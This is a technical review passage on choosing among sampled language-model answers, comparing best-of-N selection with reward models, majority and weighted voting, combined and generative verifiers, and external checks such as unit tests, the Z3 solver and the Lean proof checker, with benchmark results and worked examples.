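Benchmarks for reward models typically report how often the model scores the better of two answers higher. Gui and colleagues point out that this average gives little weight to the highest scores. In the example with a bad top 1%, a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one 55.9% of the time. If 80% of the top 1% were correct instead of 10%, that figure would rise only to 57.3%, a difference that a test with 1,000 comparisons could not reliably detect. But with 256 candidates, the chance of selecting a correct answer would rise from 15% to 80%.

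Some newer benchmarks are meant to connect their scores to practical use. Gui and colleagues cite two examples. RewardBench 2 (2025) relates accuracy across several skills to results in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and PPE (2024) is meant to identify which measures of a reward model predict the results of training with it.

Their own audit looks directly at the top. It needs labeled candidates and computes the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the top-ranked candidates minus the accuracy of all candidates. A negative value means that the highest scorers are worse than a random pick. The audit then works in two stages:

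1. On half of the data, compute the tail excess for the top four of 32 candidates. If it is negative, limit N to the value that gave the best accuracy on that half.
2. On the other half, measure whether the limit improves accuracy.

Choosing a limit on N with one half of the data and checking it on the other prevents a chance pattern from both suggesting the limit and appearing to confirm it. For each of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, each half served once for choosing and once for checking, which makes 130 tests. The limit gave a statistically significant improvement in nine tests, eight of them in programming.

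The audit predicted those nine cases very well. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess correctly identified which was which 98.3% of the time. Rank accuracy, an ordinary measure of the whole ranking, was correct 97.2% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the failing rankings were bad throughout, so an average measure could detect them, though it is misleading when the defect is confined to the top.

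For the six pairs with a negative tail excess, limiting N and soft selection based on ranks each raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. Over all 65 pairs, limiting N raised accuracy by 0.9 points and soft selection raised it by 0.7.

An audit cannot detect a defect confined to the highest-scoring answers if it has too few candidates per question. In the example, the top tenth is correct 73% of the time, well above the 43% average, so the reward model would pass an audit of the top tenth. It would fail an audit of the top 1%, but that audit requires at least 100 candidates per question.

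### Certifying a selection curve

Someone who measures accuracy at 64 values of N and picks the best one will tend to pick a value that did well partly by chance. An ordinary confidence interval for that one point doesn't account for the search. Sarkar and Baichoo instead construct a band that has at least a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve, so the guarantee holds however someone chooses N. If the band extends 1/32, or about 3 points, above and below its center, the N with the highest lower edge has a true accuracy within about 6 points of the best.

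The audit needs less sampling because it treats the benchmark as a fixed list of questions. With 64 candidates, about three quarters of the variation in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences in question difficulty. Testing every question equally often removes this source of error, so the audit doesn't need extra samples to average it out. It runs selection twice on each question and uses the disagreements between the two runs to measure the remaining randomness. It also stops generating large sets of candidates once the results for large N are settled.

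This method certified the MMLU-Pro curve with 79,133 answers, where a standard fixed design would have needed 192,000. The band contained the true curve in all 3,255 test runs on stored answers. Few answers need grading, because only an answer that scores higher than all earlier ones can be selected. The k-th answer beats all earlier ones with probability 1/k, so on average fewer than five answers in a set of 64 need grading.

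The certificate applies to the average accuracy over the listed questions. Even when that average rises smoothly with N, accuracy can vary widely between questions, from staying near 0 to staying near 1. Extending the certificate to new questions from the same source requires far more answers, because the audit must then account for differences between questions. The number required then grows with K/ε², where K is the maximum number of candidates and ε is the margin, so halving the margin requires four times as many answers.

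### The ceiling on rules that use only scores

The softer rules change how much weight each score level gets, but no weighting can make the selected answers more accurate on average than those at the best level. In the example with a bad top 1%, even a rule designed to avoid the defect by choosing only from between the 90th and 99th percentiles would be right 80% of the time. Penalties and ensembles can raise this limit by producing a better score, but they can't remove it. If all the candidates for a question are wrong, all of these rules return a wrong answer.

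These methods also don't check whether the answer they return is correct. Khattar and colleagues made the same point about robots. When the simulator predicts that an unsafe movement is safe, no rule based on the simulator's predictions can filter it out. A limit on N or a certified curve describes how often selection succeeds on questions with known answers, but a user with a new question still doesn't know whether the answer they receive is right.

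Soft rules can make a system less consistent because the choice itself is random. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 4 and the temperature is 1, two selections from the same set would return different candidates 27% of the time.

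## Voting, combined scores and verifiers that reason

Best-of-N selection ignores the fact that several candidates may end in the same answer. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses only that fact. It groups the candidates by final answer and returns the answer of the largest group, without any reward model. Score-weighted voting uses both kinds of information. It adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total. If candidate i has final answer aᵢ and score rᵢ, the two rules are

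$$\text{plain vote: }\arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} 1 \qquad\qquad \text{weighted vote: }\arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i$$

### Five candidates, three choices

In the fraction problem from Lightman and colleagues, the correct numerator is 14. Suppose a generator produces these five candidates, in this order:

| Candidate | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.71 |
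| 4 | 14 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.15 |

The answer with the highest score is 12. The plain vote is a tie between 20 and 14, and a program that breaks ties in favor of the answer that appeared first returns 20. The weighted vote returns 14, with a total of 1.17 against 0.71 for 12 and 0.33 for 20. With only five candidates, the three methods can't each choose a different answer without a tie, but with six they can. If a sixth candidate also ended in 20 and scored 0.20, the plain vote would choose 20 by three votes to two, and the weighted vote would still choose 14.

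Here the highest score fails because the reward model overrates one wrong answer, and the plain vote fails because it ignores the low scores of the answers ending in 20. The weighted vote can fail when only one candidate is correct. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) show such a case with 16 candidates in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. A scoring model gave the single correct solution its highest score, but weighted voting chose a wrong answer that had more votes.

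Weighted voting also needs scores with a meaningful zero, such as estimated probabilities of being correct. It therefore can't use the raw scores of a preference-trained reward model. Adding 1 to all six scores doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but the totals become 3.17 for the answer 14 and 3.53 for the answer 20, so the weighted vote switches to 20.

### What more votes converge to

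As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability under the generator. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that voting over many samples almost always fails if some wrong answer is more probable than the correct one. The correct answer doesn't need a majority, only a larger share than any single wrong answer. For example, if a generator is right 30% of the time and its errors are split evenly among seven wrong answers at 10% each, voting approaches 100% accuracy. The yes/no verifier from the earlier example, with its 10% false positives, levels off at 79%. If 40% of the samples instead share one wrong answer, the accuracy of voting approaches 0%.

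Over a whole benchmark, the limit of voting's accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct. In one dataset in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), this limit was 45%, although the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the questions.

Getting close to the limit can take many samples. If the correct answer is more probable than its only rival by a margin Δ, (2/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) samples are enough for it to win the vote with probability 1 − δ. For a margin of 10 percentage points and a 95% chance of success, that is about 600 samples. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the dependence on 1/Δ² is unavoidable in the worst case, so halving the margin can quadruple the number of samples needed.

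Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average. If accuracy falls from 10% to 0% on six questions in ten and rises from 60% to 100% on the other four, the average goes from 30% to 40%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on most GPQA-Diamond questions for small models. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens identified the questions where voting should be skipped.

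*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how much a better selector could add. On 150 competition problems, three open reasoning models were right 78.4% of the time by majority vote over 16 samples, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases, so no rule for choosing among them could have helped in the other 57%.

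Voting also depends on correctly identifying which answers are the same. A program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers splits the vote, and one that merges different answers can make a wrong answer win. Kim and colleagues varied the quality of this matching on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, using weighted votes over 64 candidates. Accuracy was 32.1% with the reference matching program, 30.1% with one that agreed with it 89.4% of the time, and 24.6% with random matching. Essays and software patches rarely match exactly, so plain voting is of little use for them, but a reward model can still rank them.

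### Agreement, consistency and correctness

Despite its name, self-consistency voting measures only agreement among samples, not logical consistency. Unless a method selects the answers to two related questions together under logical constraints, those answers can contradict each other even when each is unanimous. A unanimous answer may also rest on invalid reasoning.

Agreement among sampled answers is evidence of correctness only to the extent that wrong answers differ from one another. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem on five benchmarks from two Qwen3 models, each of which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same parameters. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For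 the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA-Diamond.

Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had produced at least two errors. The probability still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. But voting didn't become much less useful overall, because the models made fewer errors when they reasoned. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

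Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by the generator's own confidence, based on signals such as token probabilities and answer length, with eight model setups and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted and plain votes were both right or both wrong 98.5% of the time.

Scores from a separate reward model add new information, but weighting votes by them isn't always better than taking the answer with the highest score. When Kim and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, weighted voting was less accurate than taking the highest score on all five of their benchmarks, and plain voting was the least accurate method on each.

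### Combining weak verifiers

Ensembles that average scores treat good and bad verifiers alike. Weaver, the system that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built, estimates how reliable each verifier is and weights it accordingly, with very few labeled answers. It works in three steps:

1. Convert each verifier's scores into accept or reject, and drop verifiers that carry too little information.
2. Estimate how often each remaining verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates, based on how often the verifiers agree.
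3. Use these rates to compute each candidate's probability of being correct, and return the candidate with the highest probability.

The second step works because agreement depends on accuracy. Let verifier i accept a share tᵢ of correct candidates and fᵢ of wrong ones, and let π be the share of candidates that are correct. If the verifiers' errors are independent, then

$$P(i\text{ and }j\text{ both accept})=\pi\,t_i t_j+(1-\pi)\,f_i f_j$$

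We can compute the left side by counting verdicts, without any labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated π from labels for 1% of the questions, typically five to ten. With 33 verifiers, we have 528 such equations and only 66 unknown rates, so a program can look for the rates that fit best.

In the third step, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by tᵢ/fᵢ, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − tᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ). An acceptance from a verifier with tᵢ = 0.9 and fᵢ = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 9, while one from a verifier with tᵢ = 0.6 and fᵢ = 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.2. A simple average would give the two acceptances equal weight.

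Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and used 33 open reward models and language-model judges. The average covers MATH500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of MMLU questions:

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Simple average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
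| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 81.0% | 91.9% |

They also trained a small, 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy on GPQA Diamond with a tiny fraction of the computation, though its training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

Iyengar later used Weaver's released scores to select answers. On MATH-500, accuracy was 86% to 93%, depending on the number of candidates, well above selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, it was about 43%, lower than with a single judge call per candidate. He used 646 GPQA questions instead of the 198 in the Diamond set, so this doesn't directly contradict the 72.1%, but it suggests that good results on one benchmark don't guarantee good results on another. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, but they sorted the questions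 by the share of correct answers, which is unknown for a new question.

Another weak point is Weaver's assumption that judges make errors independently. Iyengar measured the errors of eight judges from Weaver's released data. If those errors were independent, six or more judges would accept the same wrong MATH-500 answer about 15% of the time, but they did so for a third of the wrong answers. Weaver's formula would therefore be too confident about wrong answers that most judges accept.

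Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the formula for averaging correlated errors to calculate an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, this number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). In their experiment, ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, picked the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This figure describes the loss of information and doesn't predict how accurate a vote among the judges will be.

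### Scoring the candidates together

A verifier can also learn how to use agreement among candidates. Kim and colleagues' Multi-Sequence Verifier takes as input the generator's internal activations for all the candidates' final answers at once, along with the share of candidates that agree with each answer. One small network layer combines information within each candidate, among candidates with matching answers, and across the whole set. The verifier is trained on correct/incorrect labels to estimate each candidate's probability of being correct. It averages the raw scores of candidates with the same answer before converting them to probabilities.

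With 64 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, this method reached 58.7% on AMC12, a set of American competition problems, compared with 55.2% for the best method that scored candidates separately. A version of the same network given only one candidate at a time did no better than a simple probe, so the gain came from processing the candidates together. Clear gains required at least 16 candidates.

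The learned verifier was also less sensitive to badly matched answers, because it had learned during training how much weight to give the matches. On Omni-MATH, its accuracy was 34.8% with the reference matching program and 33.6% with random matching. Its probabilities were accurate enough to stop generation early, and on MATH it equalled the best accuracy of the separate scorers with less than half the tokens. However, it needs access to the generator's activations, which users of a closed model don't have, and Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

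### Verifiers that write an assessment

In GenRM, the method that *Generative Verifiers* introduced in 2024, the verifier writes several assessments v₁ to v_K of a candidate. Its score is the average probability of "Yes" as the answer to whether the solution is correct:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_k)$$

One problem is to find how much a man saves by replacing a $60 cable package with streaming. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. One candidate solution priced the pair at $8 instead of $16 because of a missed "each", and got $42 instead of $34. An ordinary reward model scored this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier, which calculated the right price in its assessment, scored it 0.0015.

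To create training data, the researchers had a language model assess solutions while looking at a reference solution, and kept only the assessments with the right verdict. The trained verifier, which had 9 billion parameters and averaged 32 assessments of each solution, raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, which were not in its training data, it raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, but it was less certain. In one example, an assessment caught an algebra mistake that the ordinary reward model missed, but the average score for the solution was still 0.438, so other assessments must have missed the mistake.

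By July 2026, general-purpose models could judge answers without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares two candidates and rates each on a 20-level scale. As in *TrustJudge*, the score is the average of the levels, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives one candidate a 60% probability of level 5 and 40% of level 4, that candidate scores 4.6. Another with a 55/45 split scores 4.55, whereas both would score 5 if only the most likely level counted. The system repeats each rating eight times and uses three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output is right, and whether the logs show errors.

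They illustrate the method with two attempts at speeding up a database query, one correct and one not. An ordinary judge with a five-level scale scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied the two in the other 88. With averaged scores on 20 levels, the correct attempt scored higher in 77 runs and lower in 23, whereas the ordinary judge never scored the wrong attempt higher. But breaking that judge's ties at random would have picked the correct attempt only about 56% of the time.

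Comparing every pair of candidates takes a lot of computation, so the system first compares each candidate with two others and then compares every candidate with a few early leaders. For 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190. With eight repeats and three criteria, each comparison requires 24 ratings, so the 74 comparisons require 1,776.

Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the verifier for two tests with software agents:

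| Benchmark | Candidates | Average candidate | Selected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Selection achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. The three SWE-bench candidates came from different models, the best of which solved 76.8% by itself, so selection gained only 1.4 points over that model.

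Repeating a verifier's assessment reduces random variation but not systematic error. If the verifier rates a wrong candidate higher on average than the correct ones, more repeats make the wrong candidate more likely to be chosen. Similarly, in majority voting, more votes make a wrong answer more likely to be chosen if it is the model's most common answer.

### When generator and verifier share blind spots

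Suppose a verifier checks an answer by solving the problem itself and accepting the answer only if the two match. If it is the same model as the generator, it accepts each answer about as often as it produces it. Take a generator that is right 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the rest evenly over three others. The share of correct answers among those accepted is then

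$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.4^2+3\times 0.1^2}\approx 0.32$$

Writing out a full solution has raised accuracy by only two points, and the common wrong answer passes more often than the correct one. An assessment helps with slips like the overlooked "each", which a second attempt is likely to avoid, but much less with mistakes the model tends to repeat.

Real verifiers can do more than solve the problem again, but experiments show a similar pattern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested models as both solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks, with every verifier reasoning before its verdict. They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the solver's solutions overall. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own work, larger when they checked other models from the same family, and largest across families. Better solvers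 were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

Shared blind spots may not be the only reason a further check by the same model helps little. The model may have little left to catch because it already checked its work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) better isolates the effect of a model judging its own errors. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, a verifier's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. The smallest increase would raise a 30% acceptance rate to about 50%.

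Models are not always worst at finding errors in their own solutions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), where leading models checked difficult mathematics step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's. Both models and Claude Sonnet 4 itself found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Errors by stronger models are harder for any verifier to find.

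Using a verifier from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models on one leaderboard are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time.

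Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to a larger panel of leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone.

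Ma and Zhang found a similar trade-off between independence and accuracy. They replaced the majority answer only if at least five of eight further responses agreed on a different one. Further responses from the same model rarely agreed this often. Responses from a more accurate model corrected more answers than they made wrong, but the combination did not clearly beat the more accurate model alone, even with only eight samples.

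These experiments show that verifiers' errors still overlap heavily with the generator's when the verifiers reason, but they don't measure this overlap for the same verifier with and without a written assessment. Even an independent verifier could have the same problem if it shows the answer confirmation bias that Sun and colleagues describe, accepting the steps because it recognizes the answer.

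### Dividing compute between sampling and verifying

Every assessment uses computation that could have produced another candidate. If a judge call takes as much computation as a candidate, a budget of 100 units allows 50 candidates with one call each or 10 candidates with nine calls each. Which is better depends on whether the extra calls separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Iyengar measured this with the eight judges from the Weaver data, calling a randomly chosen judge each time and taking the majority verdict. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio of the two rates, which determines the accuracy limit when there are many candidates, fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, using nine calls instead of one led to 7% more correct answers and 25% fewer wrong ones being accepted.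 With 64 candidates, accuracy rose by 4.8 points.

His planning method, SPLIT, starts from a pilot, a set of labeled tasks with a few dozen answers each. It estimates how hard the tasks are, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly repeated verdicts agree. It then predicts the success of each possible division of the budget and picks the best. The table shows how many percentage points each policy lost on new tasks compared with the best division in hindsight:

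| Policy | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Nine verifier calls did worse than one even on GPQA, where extra calls improve the verdicts, because they left too little of the budget for generating candidates.

The same planner can also choose which generators to use. When the budget was too small for one sample from a stronger model, three samples from a smaller model solved 36% of MATH problems, while always using the strongest model produced no answer. Mixing models brought limited gains because they tend to fail on the same problems. Combining Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B added 1.6 points on MATH, whereas it would have added 5 if they had failed independently.

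Iyengar tested SPLIT on coding agents, using 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified and a language model that estimated whether each patch was correct. With a single attempt, SPLIT accepted the patch without a check. It used a lenient threshold with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more. SPLIT lost 0.33 points compared with the best thresholds in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.62 and picking an attempt at random lost 3.58. To keep its loss this small, SPLIT needed separate estimates of the verifier's errors on easy and hard issues, because the verifier was more lenient on easy ones. With average error rates, it lost 2.36 points. With two or more attempts, returning the patch with the highest score did better than any threshold.

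A pilot study has to resemble the system its results will be applied to. Iyengar also examined 175 coding agents that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, and his coverage forecasts from a few of the oldest agents were far too low for the newer ones. A verifier's threshold should likewise be set for the generator it will be used with. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The difference disappeared when he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

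## Tests, solvers and proof checkers compared with learned scores

An external check runs a program or checks a proof, so polished prose and familiar-looking answers can't affect its result as they can affect a trained model's score. But it checks something narrower than what the user asked, such as whether a program passes certain tests, whether one formula follows from others, or whether a proof establishes a formal statement. A pass is more useful when what was checked closely matches the user's question.

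### What passing a test suite establishes

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A pass shows that the program gives the right output within the time limit on the tested inputs, but not on any others. If a bug affects 1% of inputs and the tests use random inputs, ten tests miss it 90% of the time and 500 tests miss it less than 1% of the time. Real bugs often affect only unusual inputs, such as an empty list, and the test writer has to think of those.

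Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that each come with a basic test suite. The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. They used the basic suite as the verifier and the extended suite to measure true quality, so a false positive was a program that passed the basic suite but failed the extended one. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They left out tasks on which the two suites conflicted, so every program that counted as correct also passed the basic tests.

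One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One false positive converted decimal numbers to integers, an error the basic tests missed because they contained only integers. Other false positives failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. False positives also followed style instructions, such as naming conventions, less often than correct programs did.

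### Why a weak model may never catch up

Among the programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. The trend was nearly linear and held across several model families, including Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. It came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

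Resampling returns the first program that passes, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. Suppose that 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, while a strong model gets 85% of tasks right on its first attempt. The weak model then can't match a single attempt by the strong one, however many programs it writes. In general, this happens whenever

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct}\mid\text{passes the tests})$$

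Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

The argument assumes that the basic tests alone decide which program to return. A second verifier that ranks the passing programs could raise the cap, and so could better tests. People wrote the tests in these benchmarks, but users rarely have tests ready for a new problem. If a language model writes them, some may list the wrong expected output, and correct programs will fail them.

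### When a wrong program costs more than none

A program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. To account for this, Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program, a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 to a wrong program that passed the tests, and a score of 0 if no program passed. They used 200 programs per HumanEval task and averaged over 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though computation carried no penalty. If the penalty for a wrong program is high enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

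Later attempts are riskier, even though each attempt is independent of the ones before it, because the system keeps sampling only on tasks where every earlier attempt failed the tests, and those are mostly hard tasks. The paper illustrates this effect with a simplified model that uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator solves them in 87% of attempts. The rest are hard, and it solves them in 13% of attempts. All correct programs pass the tests, and so do 25% of wrong ones.

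| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |

On a hard task, an attempt produces a correct program 13% of the time and a wrong program that passes 0.87 × 0.25 ≈ 22% of the time. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should therefore stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, the system shouldn't try at all.

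The limit on useful attempts is not always low, and it depends on the model and on how much harm an error does. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose slowly for Code Llama and the Command models, so making many more attempts was worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Stronger models and harder-to-catch mistakes

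In 2026, Iyengar repeated the comparison of weak and strong models on the same HumanEval and MBPP programs and on new data from CodeContests, but instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass the basic tests. On HumanEval, this share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. MBPP and CodeContests showed the same pattern. Stronger models' mistakes are probably subtler, so basic tests miss more of them.

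This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because stronger models also make far fewer mistakes. Suppose a weak model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them correct, and 1.5% of the 900 wrong ones pass. About 12% of the passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model gets 850 of 1,000 right and 31% of its 150 wrong programs pass, only about 5% of the passing programs are wrong. A user choosing among passing programs is still better off with the strong model. But a test suite that caught a certain share of an old generator's mistakes may not catch the same share of a new generator's.

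How often wrong programs pass depends partly on the tests. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs. Gui and colleagues found that several reward models ranked wrong Python programs above correct ones. Even basic tests avoid this failure, because explanatory prose around a program doesn't affect its output.

### Checking reasoning with a solver

Tests don't apply to an argument about whether someone qualifies for a tax benefit. A solver can check such an argument, but first it needs a translation into logic. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, use a language model to translate and the solver Z3 to check. The system handles each step of a solution in turn:

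1. The language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts the statements established so far. If it does, the system reports a contradiction.
3. Z3 checks whether the formula follows from those statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. If neither holds, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, in a source document or in common knowledge. It translates them, and Z3 checks the step again.
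5. If the step still doesn't follow, the system reports it as ungrounded.

The system also reports steps it can't translate. To test whether a formula F follows from premises P, a solver searches for a case in which P is true and F is false. If it proves that no such case exists, F follows.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the solution is that he is at most 18 that year. This doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The next step is that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. This follows from a broader rule in the source document, which covers everyone under 21 who lives with a parent. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies follows from these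 steps. If the conclusion had been that he doesn't qualify, the solver would have found a contradiction.

A pass establishes that the translated steps follow from the translated premises, but not that the translation is faithful. If the language model dropped the condition about living with a parent when translating the rule, the solver would accept a solution that grants the benefit to a 19-year-old who lives alone. A translation error can also make a valid step fail, for example if the model turns "at most 18" into "under 18".

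A false premise causes the same problem. The premise that everyone born in 2005 is over 21 in 2023 implies that Charlie doesn't qualify, and a solver can't detect that the premise is false unless it conflicts with something already established. This risk is built into the method because the language model looks for premises that would make a step follow. It can even supply the step itself as a premise, as it did for Charlie's birth year and living situation. That is harmless if the question states the same facts, but circular if the premise has no other support.

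As a safeguard, a language model checks the premises using a second prompt. Across the three datasets, it rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from the question or document as supported there, and 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises as acceptable. A solution often needs several premises. If it needs three, and each independently has a 90% chance of being acceptable, all three are acceptable only 73% of the time. The safeguard is also a learned judgment, so the whole check is only partly external.

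Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA):

| Dataset | Correct answers, all solutions | Solutions that pass | Correct answers, passing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 5 on ProofWriter, where the problems already consist of explicit facts and rules, by about 1.7 on SARA, and by only 1.2 on BioASQ. Most correct solutions fail the check on SARA and BioASQ, so a system that returned only approved answers would often return nothing. However, final answers measure the check only indirectly, because it is meant to find invalid reasoning, and some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer that way.

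Without the search for missing premises, only 3.3% of solutions passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Ordinary reasoning leaves many premises unstated, and a solver can't check it until they are added.

### Why an accepted proof needs no ranking

A proof checker's input is already a formal proof, so individual steps don't need to be translated. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, users write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every proof. They can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

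If Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is a theorem, so one accepted candidate is enough and a score could not make it more certain. Suppose a generator proves a statement in 1% of its attempts. With 1,000 attempts, it almost surely produces a proof that Lean accepts. The yes/no verifier from the earlier example would select a correct candidate only 8% of the time. With a proof checker, accuracy equals coverage, so more samples never lower it.

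Ranking can still matter for qualities other than correctness. Hales reports that an AI-written formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions originally had about 500,000 lines and later shrank to about 200,000. Both versions prove the theorem, but the shorter one is easier to maintain.

A rejection establishes much less, since the statement may still be true and the proof's only error may be a single wrong name. A file that compiles isn't always a complete proof. Lean lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry" and add their own axioms, so an automated check has to rule out both.

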